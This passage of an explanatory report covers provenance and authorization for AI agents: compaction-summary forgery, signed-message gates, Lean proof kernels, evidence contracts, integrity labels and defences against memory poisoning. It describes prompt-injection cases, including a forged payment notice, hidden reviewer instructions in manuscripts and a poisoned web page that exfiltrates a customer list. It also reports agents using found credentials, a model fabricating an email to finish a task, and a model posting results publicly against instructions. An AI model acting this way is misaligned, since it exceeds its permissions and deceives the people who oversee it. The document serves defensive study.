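A better model might write more careful summaries or more sceptical policies. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can achieve. Let t be all the text that an authorizer reads, including one record such as the landlord's notice. Sometimes a legitimate source wrote that record, and sometimes an attacker did. Let P_L describe how likely each possible text is in the legitimate case, and P_A how likely it is in the attacker's case. Finally, let p_L and p_A be the chances that the authorizer permits a payment to the account in the record. Then

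p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P_L and P_A assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if legitimate and forged texts have the same distribution, and 1 if their distributions do not overlap.

An authorizer that sees only t must treat a given text the same way whoever wrote it. So the two chances can differ only because some texts turn up more often in one case than in the other, and TV measures how far apart the chances can be.

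If TV is 0.1, an authorizer that permits payment for 95% of legitimate notices must also permit it for at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates the legitimate notices perfectly, TV is 0 and the authorizer must permit payment for 95% of forged notices too. An authorizer could make the gap between the two rates equal to TV by permitting payment whenever t is more likely in the legitimate case, but it would need to know both sets of probabilities.

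The authorizer can avoid accepting forgeries by refusing every notice, but then it also refuses legitimate ones. It can do better with reliable information about who wrote what, but the theorem assumes it has none. Before compaction, message roles supply some of this information because they distinguish the user's messages from tool output. They cannot distinguish a genuine notice from a forged one that arrives through the same tool. The argument does not depend on the author's motives, so the limit also applies to an honest accountant's mistaken memo.

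### Giving the authorizer the user's actual words

Fei and colleagues therefore let the authorizer read only what the user typed, while the agent still reads the summary. When a user message arrives, the software attaches a short code computed from the message, its place in the session and a secret key. Altering the message without the key makes the code invalid. During compaction, the software copies all the user messages word for word and signs the complete list. Before Progent writes a new policy, a gate checks the codes, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, the policy permits nothing.

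The count prevents someone from leaving out the latest message, which might be a cancellation. A gate that checked only whether each message was genuine would accept an old request after the user had withdrawn it.

The researchers tested the gate on 40 AgentDojo episodes that contained attacks. The table includes the same episodes without compaction for comparison.

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Policies naming the attacker | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
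|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | Only the user's messages | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| User's request | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that got through the gate had also succeeded without compaction. The gate withstood all eight adaptive attacks the researchers tried. Its overhead is small, at 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request, plus two 32-byte keys and three counters per session and a 32-byte code for each message and compaction. Agents that read the summary completed fewer tasks than those with the full conversation, but the gate is probably not the cause. With the summary as a tool result and no gate, they completed 18 tasks, one fewer than with the gate.

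OpenAI has made a simpler change to Guardian, the program that reviews Codex's actions. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues edited saved summaries so that they said the user had a pending payment to the attacker. The earlier version of Guardian approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases, and the new version approved it in none.

The researchers have tested their gate only on replayed sessions, mostly with an older small model as the agent, and have not yet built it into a commercial product. When a user lets a document supply a detail, the gate does not protect against a forged document. It also treats anything the user pastes into a message as the user's own words.

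The gate also wouldn't establish that invoice 4471 was approved. It could prove that the clerk asked for the payment, which would keep a request invented in a summary from passing. But the clerk has no authority to approve $8,400, so the company would still need the controller's decision.

### Manuscripts with instructions to their reviewers

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in manuscripts to influence the AI tools that some peer reviewers use. The instructions were in white or microscopic text that a person would not notice but a language model would read. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for common phrases and found 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two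 for both. The other three supplied an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and weaknesses to dismiss as minor.

Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a real trap could use an instruction that didn't benefit the author, such as a request to review a different paper.

The 18 cases are a minimum, since authors could remove the text before posting a paper publicly. They show that people tried this, but not that it ever got a paper accepted. In Lin's own tests, the hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. Other experiments found large effects, including one cited by Lin in which the average score rose from 5.34 to 7.99. A later survey, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), describes research in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific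 content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

A reviewer has to read the manuscript but isn't always allowed to give it to an AI tool. Elsevier, for example, prohibited this at the time. Once the tool has the text, the author can influence the review, but no journal lets authors decide the verdict on their own work. If the reviewer submits the tool's output unchanged, the editor receives the author's praise under the reviewer's name. The reviewer's standing then gives weight to an opinion the reviewer never formed, much as a user's role gives weight to a model's summary.

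A document can also override a principal's decision without any hidden text or hostile author. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack but followed a benchmark's ordinary instructions and posted them publicly on GitHub.

### Credentials within an agent's reach

Unlike a memo, a credential grants access by itself. An access token for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, works for whoever presents it. An agent that can read the token can therefore do whatever the token allows, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

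In March 2026, Anthropic gave an example from its internal log of agents' mistakes in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The company attributed this to an "overeager" model taking initiative in a way the user did not intend. The incident shows an agent moving a credential without permission, but not using it to log in.

*Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video commentary by Claudius Papirus, describes an agent doing that as well, in a case from Anthropic's internal testing. The model needed to log in to GitHub, searched the system, found another person's token and used it without asking. The account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence for the details.

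Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a more systematic test. The company gave models computer tasks with no legitimate solution and left obvious ways to cheat, such as credentials that would get past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to use these ways to cheat. However, it often found other workarounds without asking, even when its instructions discouraged them. For example, when a task required forwarding an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it.

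Credentials that an assistant finds in documents are a problem even for companies that check approvals outside the model. A memo about invoice 4471 would have no effect on a payment system that looked up the controller's decision directly. But if the controller's password were in the same folder as the memo, the assistant could log in as her and approve the payment, and the system would record the approval as her decision.

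## When does supplied material count as proof or verification?

Supplied material can count as proof, but only after a trusted program has checked it. If someone writes a mathematical proof in enough detail, a computer can check every step, and the result is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or an anonymous email. An approval, however, depends on who gives it, so a company has to find out where it came from.

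### How a proof kernel works

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. These programs are large, with libraries of known results and tools that search for proofs, and a mistake anywhere in that code might cause them to accept a false theorem.

In the 1970s, Robin Milner and his colleagues found a way to limit this risk in a proof assistant called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). LCF stores theorems as a special type of value that only one small part of the program, the kernel, can create. The kernel contains the basic rules of logic and little else. One rule, for example, takes a theorem A and a theorem "A implies B" and returns the theorem B. Other code must call these rules to obtain a theorem, so if the kernel is correct, a faulty search tool may waste time or miss a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

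Lean differs slightly in that components outside the kernel build a complete proof, which the kernel checks before Lean records the theorem. In both designs, search results, hints and a model's output can suggest steps, but the kernel determines whether they are valid.

The limit that Fei and colleagues proved for approvals is not a problem for proofs, because a "forged" proof that passes every check is a valid proof.

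### A retrieved lemma in Lean

In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Subtracting a number and adding it back therefore doesn't always return the original number, since 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. Suppose a model wants to prove that a − b + b = a, and a search of Lean's library returns this lemma:

```lean
Nat.sub_add_cancel : m ≤ n → n - m + m = n
```

It states that if m is at most n, then subtracting m from n and adding it back gives n. The lemma is clearly relevant, and the model tries it in two settings:

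```lean
example (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a - b + b = a :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h   -- rejected

example (a b : Nat) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h   -- accepted
```

In each example, h is an assumption the proof may use. The lemma requires b ≤ a to give a − b + b = a, and the accepted example supplies that condition. The rejected example supplies a ≤ b instead, so Lean reports a mismatch before the proof reaches the kernel, which would also have rejected it. The rejection is correct because the equation is false when a is 3 and b is 5.

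The line of proof is identical in both examples. In each, the lemma is true, relevant, and from the same library, but these facts do not settle whether it proves the statement.

Mistakes like this are common. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that writes Lean proofs. Its largest sources of error were misidentified or misused theorems and proof commands from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. A tool for searching Mathlib improved the results, but feedback on failed attempts and a memory of earlier attempts helped more.

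In one system, Lean's compiler tests each proposed proof, and ordinary code then looks for missing steps and extra assumptions. A language model reviews whatever passes, mainly to confirm that the theorem is still the intended one. The reviewer can send a proof back, but it cannot approve one that the compiler has rejected. A mistaken objection can only waste time or make the system discard a valid proof. But if the reviewer overlooks a changed theorem, the system can report success on the wrong problem, so this check still depends on a model's judgement.

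Ordinary code can do part of this job. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a website where people can try five proof assistants. When its search tool fills a gap in a proof, the software checks that the rest of the text has not changed, and a separate verifier checks the theorem again. Nagashima also cites a warning from Lean's developers that opening a Lean file can run arbitrary code. A supplied proof could therefore do damage while someone is checking it, and ProofStudio runs the proof assistants inside virtual machines with no network connection.

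### Where recent systems draw the line

*ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) lists the trusted parts of its system. A language model writes an outline of a proof, and each step names a goal, a method such as induction, and the facts it relies on. The kernel turns each step into exact claims that need proof. For example, if a step splits a problem into two cases according to a condition c, the kernel creates one claim that assumes c and another that assumes "not c".

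The kernel either proves each claim with its own rules or calls an outside solver. The solver's answer counts only if it comes with a certificate, a record detailed enough for a small trusted program to check. Kommuru and colleagues pass retrieved lemmas to the model as "non-trusted hints" and trust only the kernel, the certificate checker and the store of accepted proofs. If a step uses a lemma whose conditions don't hold, as in the rejected Lean example, the kernel reports an unsatisfied precondition and the model revises that step.

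The paper later adds another trusted component, the code that translates claims into the solver's format. If this code changes the meaning of a claim, the solver may return a valid certificate for a different claim. The checker would accept the certificate, and the kernel would record a claim that nobody had proved.

Most mathematical arguments exist only in ordinary language, and formalizing research can take experts months or years. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) therefore use the structure of a formal proof but not a formal language. A model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks them one at a time. For each check, it receives the module and the premises and conclusions of any other modules the argument uses, and it must assume those other modules are correct.

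This separates the argument being checked from the results the checker may assume, much as a proof assistant does. But a proof assistant's kernel cannot apply a theorem in a stronger form than the one it has stored, whereas this checker is only told what to assume, and nothing prevents it from accepting an argument that treats an earlier result as stronger than it is.

One example is a flawed solution to an Olympiad problem. An earlier lemma established that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, but a later argument used it as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. This claim is stronger than the lemma, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but contains a positive and a negative number. The checker detected the mistake. Lean would have rejected the step because the lemma does not match the claim it was used to support, but here the check depended on the model detecting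 the difference.

The method is still useful. On three collections of proofs, it found more of the errors than a model that judged each proof as a whole, at any level of precision (the share of reported errors that are real). On competition problems, however, both found only about 90% of the errors.

Barkallah and colleagues run the whole procedure k times and accept a proof only if every run accepts it. Suppose that a single run accepts a flawed proof with probability q and rejects a sound one with probability f. If the runs were independent, the chances of passing all k would be

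flawed proof: qᵏ  sound proof: (1 − f)ᵏ

If each run misses a flaw 30% of the time (q) and rejects a sound proof 5% of the time (f), a flawed proof would pass all eight runs about 0.007% of the time and a sound one about 66% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the real protection is weaker than this calculation because the same model does every run and may repeat its mistakes.

### What a checked proof leaves open

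A proof assistant's kernel checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Before relying on the result, someone still needs to check whether the proof is complete, what it assumes, and whether the theorem means what its author intended.

Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that they can work on the rest of a file. Lean accepts even the false statement about a − b + b when its proof is "sorry", although it prints a warning. Nagashima points out that the Check button in ProofStudio also accepts files with such gaps, so a file can pass the check while its main theorem is unproved.

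Assumptions can come from supplied material. Suppose that a colleague's note lists a − b + b = a as an established result, and a model adds it to a Lean file as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof:

```lean
axiom from_note (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a
```

Later proofs can now use from_note, and the kernel will accept them because they do follow from the axiom. But the axiom is false. It implies that 5 equals 3, and Lean can prove any statement from that contradiction. The model has turned a claim in the note into an assumption, which is status loss inside a proof assistant. Lean's "#print axioms" command can at least expose the problem, because it lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one Lean uses for "sorry".

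A complete proof with no extra axioms can still prove the wrong theorem. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a reader of an OpenAI announcement noticed that one of the formal problems applied a rule to the function f instead of g. Someone replied, acknowledging that the typo had made the problem much easier, but the proof was still valid for the problem as written. The missing step is to check whether a formal statement captures what people wanted to prove, which Nagashima calls validation.

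A formal proof may also fail to show that the written argument it came from is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The statement is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that compiled. That proof established the theorem, but the user's argument was still wrong.

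Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI published a paper with Lean files that it described as formalizations of the paper's results. One estimate in the paper relies on four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest result in Lean needs five, so Lean has checked a weaker estimate. A bound on pressure and the argument for it also differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they object to treating the code as a check of every lemma in the paper.

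They also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was providing Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and would add more. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI released in August, came with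 Lean certificates for all ten results.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, and OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. The 17 affected manuscripts made up about 2% of the collection, but this counts only the errors found by then.

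The two dependent manuscripts failed because they relied on an incorrect result. Lean would not have accepted the step with the sign error. But a model translating the argument into Lean might have corrected the sign without mentioning it, as GPT-6 Astra did with the factors, leaving the mistake in the manuscript.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the proofs Lean has not checked and thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant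 to him, and Lean had verified just one.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have made it harder for readers to extend their confidence in the checked results to the unchecked ones. An assistant that retrieves one of OpenAI's manuscripts could make the same mistake, because it cannot tell from the statement "OpenAI formalized many of the proofs" whether the proof in that manuscript was formalized.

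OpenAI also consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. The group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The consultation is evidence of how OpenAI prepared the release, but it does not verify any theorem.

### What a test report can establish

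Formal proofs can also cover software. Nagashima cites a report that Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove that, under stated assumptions, code in 123 open-source libraries does not crash, though code that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

For most software, the evidence consists of test results, security scans and reviews. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes rules for when such evidence may count towards a step such as releasing a program. The design, the Agile-V Assurance Spine, has six stages. The table applies them to a test report for a new release.

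| Stage | Question about the test report |
|---|---|
| Present | Does a report exist? |
| Structurally complete | Does it contain every required part? |
| Sufficient | Does the evidence establish everything the claim requires? |
| Admissible | Does it concern this exact version of the program, under the current rules? |
| Eligible | Has the release met its other conditions, including any approvals? |
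| Effect-authorized | Do all of these conditions still hold at the moment of release? |

Material can pass one stage and fail the next. For example, a complete report with excellent results is no use if the tests ran on last week's version. The final stage repeats the important checks just before the release, following the principle of complete mediation.

To decide what a piece of evidence can establish, Koch uses the rule

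TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

Here e is an item of evidence, and properties(e) is the set of facts it is presented as establishing. The tool that produced it is source(e), and Cap(source(e)) is the set of facts that the tool's profile allows it to establish. The symbol ∩ means that a fact must be in both sets. The profile comes from a registry that the agent and the tool cannot change, so a tool cannot expand its role by listing more facts in its reports.

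Suppose a test runner submits a report that claims "tests pass" and "human approved", but its profile covers only test results. Then

properties(e) = {tests pass, human approved}

Cap(test runner) = {tests pass}

TrustedProps(e) = {tests pass}

Koch's strict contract rejects the whole item, whereas a lenient system could keep the test result and ignore the approval. A test runner that starts to report approvals may be faulty or tampered with, so its test results should be rechecked too, although rejecting them seems wasteful if the tests passed. Under the strict contract, the runner would have to submit a report that contains only "tests pass".

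That report would not be enough for a release that needs both facts. The trusted facts from all the passing evidence must together cover Req(c), which is everything that a claim c requires. "Human approved" would therefore have to come from a source whose profile includes approvals, such as a system in which the responsible manager records her decisions. Koch also blocks the claim if any supporting evidence shows a failure. If someone runs the tests five times and only one run passes, the claim is blocked, provided that all five results reach the system.

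Likewise, a language model's review cannot establish that a separate organisation has checked the work, even if the reviewer is a different model with a different prompt. Permission to go ahead also doesn't turn a failed check into a passed one. If someone with authority decides to release a program despite a missing test, the test is recorded as "waived" instead of "pass".

Microcosm's *Formal math & proof*, the documentation of a small software project, describes a similar restriction. The software ignores the "pass" label in a supplied record and recomputes the result from the underlying files. Even if the record passes, the software does not treat it as a proof, because this part of the project never runs the Lean proof checker.

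The Assurance Spine is a design, and Koch reports no results from its use in production. The published code passes its own tests on prepared scenarios, but the part that runs agents does not yet match the latest rules. Koch proposes comparing the design with simpler policies, such as accepting an agent's claim that a task is finished or accepting any signed evidence, but reports no results from this comparison. The rules also depend on accurate profiles. If a company mistakenly let the test runner report approvals, the contract would accept the test runner's claim that a human had approved the release.

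### What a citation establishes

An AI assistant's written answer usually has no kernel or capability profile behind it, but it may have citations. Readers can use a citation to look for the source, which may not support the sentence and sometimes does not exist.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports two studies of fabricated references, both by a team at Columbia University. Among papers indexed in PubMed, a database of medical and life sciences research, the share containing fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In a broader collection of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing, it rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in the first three months of 2026.

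These figures describe published papers, so they are not an error rate for AI assistants. They also exclude real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for. The same article describes a retracted study of China's space industry that had errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references and cited a government policy document on eye health. A check that looked only for invented references would have accepted that citation.

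Software can confirm that a source exists and that a quotation matches it word for word, but judging whether the passage supports the claim requires interpretation. A person or a language model can do this, though with a model there is the same risk of overlooking a stretched claim as in the Olympiad proof.

A relevant source can also support one claim without supporting a closely related one. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder explained in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the model had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, the owner of the website that listed the problems as "open", used the word to mean only that he did not know of a solution. The papers were evidence that the problems had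 been solved, but not that GPT-5 had solved them.

If the invoice assistant reported that finance had approved the payment and cited the memo, the link would work and the quotation would be exact, but the citation would support only a claim about the memo's contents, not the claim that finance had approved the payment.

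## What should the metadata record, and who may write it?

A citation leads a reader back to the memo. Before relying on the memo for a payment, the company also needs to know, for example, who put it in the folder, when, and which questions this kind of document can settle. Engineers call such information metadata, but they use the word for two things that offer very different protection.

Metadata about a memo can be a label in the model's input or a record kept outside it. Software prints the label, such as "Source: shared folder, unverified", above the memo's text. The model receives the label as a few more tokens, which may or may not change what it does. Ordinary code writes the record when the memo arrives and reads it again before any payment. Such records separate supplied material from authority, provided that the system enforces them and neither the memo nor the model can change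 them.

### Labels in the prompt

Printed labels do affect models. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, a thesis at Leiden University, tested how authorship labels change which sources a model cites. GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from retrieved passages, only one of which contained the answer, and had to cite the relevant ones. In some runs, each passage was labeled as written by a human or a language model, and some of these labels were deliberately false.

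In the most informative runs, people had written all the passages and only the labels changed. When the passage containing the answer was labeled as written by a human and the others as written by a language model, an average of 57.4% of Llama 3's citations per question were correct. With the labels reversed, the figure was 45.7%. For GPT-4 the figures were 69.1% and 65.8%. Abolghasemi reports that authorship information changed the quality of citations by 3 to 18% across the experiments, although who wrote a passage doesn't affect whether it contains the answer.

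These are old models, and a wrong citation usually does less harm than a wrong payment. But Abolghasemi points out that people could add authorship information to their own documents to attract citations. The memo's author could likewise type "Source: finance system, verified" at the top, and the model would receive it in much the same form as a genuine label.

Even an accurate label may not prevent an action. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied notes that an agent writes during one task and uses in a later one. In one test, the notes included readable remarks about their sources, but no program outside the model checked those sources before the agent acted. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the notes, 29 of 30 attacks succeeded, compared with 26 of 30 for notes without the remarks. With Llama 3 8B, all 30 succeeded with or without the remarks.

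Printed labels can still make a model more cautious, as the warning that Fei and colleagues added to their summaries did. They take little effort to add, so there is no reason to leave them out, but a company shouldn't rely on them to stop a payment.

### A record for the memo

Suppose a junior accountant uploaded the memo on Monday morning. The table shows what the company's software could record about the memo, and what could go wrong if the memo or the model supplied each entry instead.

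| Field | Entry for the memo | Who writes it | Risk if the memo or the model writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin channel | Upload to the shared invoice folder | The program that receives the file | The memo could claim to come from the finance system |
| Authenticated author | The junior accountant's account | The login service | The memo could name the controller as its author |
| Time received | Monday, 10:42 | The server | An old memo could pass for a new one |
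| Content hash | A code computed from the memo's text | The storage software | Someone could change the memo and its code together |
| Transformations | None so far | The software that runs each conversion or summary | A summary could lose its link to the memo |
| Verification status | Not checked | The program or person who carries out the check | The word "verified" in the text could count as a check |
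| Permitted uses | Reading and quoting, but not settling approval | Code that applies company policy | The memo could authorize the payment |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. If someone changes even one character of the text, the code will almost certainly change, so the software can check whether the memo still matches its record. An edited memo needs a new record, and its verification status goes back to "not checked".

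That entry should also be distinct from "failed" and from an empty field. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a format for records about AI answers. When a measurement is unavailable, the record must mark it as missing and give a reason, and software may not substitute zero or a default score. Both authors belong to the organisation that develops the system they describe, but the rule makes sense regardless, because without it a payment program might treat an empty status field as a pass.

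The permitted uses depend on the question. The AI system may use the contract to determine whom to pay, for example, but not whether the controller has approved the payment. Koch's source profiles apply the same idea to software evidence.

The model can still add useful comments, such as "probably relates to invoice 4471". The software should store them in a separate field that the payment code ignores.

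### What a signature establishes

Within one company, a login can identify the memo's author, and a digital signature can do the same for a document from another organisation. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from the document, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If the code is valid, someone with the private key signed exactly this text.

The C2PA standard uses signatures for records of how someone created or edited an image, video or other media file, and the in-toto standard uses them for statements about the steps that produced a piece of software. Signatures help a recipient check who made a statement and whether anyone has altered it since. The statement may still be false, and even a true statement doesn't necessarily give permission for anything.

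Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, sets out an experimental format for signed records of AI decisions and says plainly that the holder of a valid key can sign a false report. The format has three levels of assurance:

- AIREP-Core means that a record has the right structure and its hashes match. Anyone can fabricate a record that passes.
- AIREP-Authenticated means that the signature also matches a key that the verifier has already accepted as the producer's. A key that appears only in the record itself doesn't count.
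- AIREP-Witnessed means that an independent party has also signed the latest entry in a chain of records, so that the verifier can detect if someone has removed entries made before that point.

None of these levels establishes that the reported event took place. Abak also lets the verifier's own settings determine which signature algorithm to use. The record names an algorithm for information only, because a forger could otherwise try to choose an easier check.

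AIREP has separate records for a decision, the instruction that follows it, the execution of that instruction and the observed effect. For invoice 4471, a signed record of the controller's decision would not show that the bank received an instruction, and a signed record of a completed transfer would not show that she had approved it.

If the junior accountant signed the memo, the company could be more confident that the author field in its record was correct, but the memo's permitted uses would stay the same.

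### The label on a summary

So far, the record describes the memo as it arrived. Suppose the assistant now combines the contract and the memo in one note. A record that named only the assistant as the source would hide the note's reliance on the memo, and status loss would affect the records as well as the text.

The usual solution is to make a derived item no more trusted than its least trusted source. K. J. Biba set out this principle in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Military security rules at the time dealt mainly with who could read secret information. Biba gave the example of a database of transport routes. Many people may need to read it, but corrupting it would disrupt logistics in a national emergency. He therefore assigned integrity levels to both programs and data. The level for data depends on how much damage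 an improper change could do.

The memo's record can include a similar mark, an integrity label, which shows how far the system may rely on the memo's origin when deciding on an action.

Under one of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, a program s that reads an item o drops to the lower of their two levels:

new level(s) = min(level(s), level(o))

The program may then change only items at or below its new level. Suppose that information passes from item o₁ to o₂ and onwards to oₙ, with a program reading each item and writing the next. After reading o₁, the first program's level is no higher than that of o₁, so o₂ cannot be higher either. The same applies at every step:

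level(oₙ) ≤ … ≤ level(o₂) ≤ level(o₁)

Copying or rewriting therefore cannot raise the level of the information, however many programs take part.

Suppose that the invoice company gives ordinary uploads level 1 and signed contracts from its contracts system level 2. The label of the assistant's note is then

label(note) = min(label(contract), label(memo)) = min(2, 1) = 1

If the assistant writes an email based on the note and the contract, the email also gets level 1. Leaving out the words "according to a memo" doesn't change the label, because the software calculates it from the recorded sources, not the wording.

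The main objection to this approach is that low labels can spread until they prevent useful work. The MITRE report acknowledges this problem. A program can lose the right to change files it needs just by reading a low-level item, and the only remedy is to restart the program. In a variant where the levels of files can also drop, careless reading and writing could eventually bring every program and file down to the lowest level. In the invoice example, an assistant that had read the junior accountant's memo could no longer pay any invoice, even one that the controller had approved.

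### Labels from the arrival channel

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) applies the rule to notes that an agent keeps between sessions. In one example, a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent rewrites the page as a note in its own words. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the list.

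The design, called TMA-NM, assumes an attacker can control any outside content the agent stores, including web pages, documents and tool outputs. It also assumes the attacker cannot forge labels, break the cryptography or use the channel through which the user authorizes actions. Software labels each item by the channel it arrives through, never by its content. Louck makes all the guarantees conditional on the system correctly identifying who is using each channel.

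Louck calls ways of hiding an untrusted origin "laundering". An agent may paraphrase an attacker's text, or a trusted tool may repeat it. In both cases, TMA-NM gives the result the label of its least trusted input. An attacker may also plant several texts that appear to confirm one another, but TMA-NM counts only confirmations from trusted sources.

Before a consequential action, a gate checks the value that matters most for security, such as the recipient of a payment. If that value came from an untrusted item, the gate blocks the action unless two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user has freshly authorized that exact action. The system also logs its decisions, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one so that later changes are detectable.

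To test the logic, Louck described a small version of the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system can change step by step. A program then examined all 3,270 states the system could reach with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two confirmations. In none of them had an untrusted item caused a consequential action without confirmation or authorization.

The checker found violations when the gate relied on an item's content or on a derivation record that paraphrasing could erase. In one violation, the agent stored an untrusted item, paraphrased it and acted on it. A further machine check and an argument by hand suggest that TMA-NM's guarantee also holds for larger systems, but Louck does not claim a complete machine-checked proof for every size.

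The main experiment used eight language models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, direct attacks use the attacker's text unchanged, and the next column gives the average for the three kinds of laundering.

| How the gate decides | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% |
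| It judges the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| It follows records of derivation | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| It tracks labels within a session and assumes that stored notes are clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| It uses labels from the arrival channel (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attacks of each kind, so the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is 2.0%. In a separate test with Mem0, a memory system in commercial use, attacks succeeded in half of the 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it. The agent carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions both with and without the defence.

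The comparison with other approaches is weaker evidence because Louck wrote simplified versions of them. The fourth row represents CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that track labels, and assumes they treat everything in memory as clean. It doesn't measure either system as its developers built it.

The zeros for TMA-NM are also what one would expect from a fixed rule with correct labels. They are evidence that the rule works as intended whichever model proposes the action, but they don't show how often a company would label its channels correctly.

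Louck also tested what happens when an attacker takes over trusted sources. No attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. With two sources that shared an upstream provider, 67% succeeded if the gate counted them separately, and none did if it accounted for the shared provider. Wu and colleagues describe the same weakness in an example where three approvers share one system for recovering their credentials.

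Even with correct labels, the design has gaps. Untrusted notes can still bias the agent's ordinary answers, because the gate checks only consequential actions. The model could also assemble a dangerous value from several harmless-looking fragments. Some of the experiments used text comparison to identify which note had supplied a value, and an attacker could evade this by disguising the value.

Under the confirmation rule, two trusted databases could confirm the supplier's account number for invoice 4471 even if no one had approved the payment. A gate that checked only the recipient might also find nothing untrusted if the recipient and amount came from trusted files and only the claim about approval came from the memo. The company would have to make approval a separate requirement that only the controller's decision could meet.

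### Separate labels for separate claims

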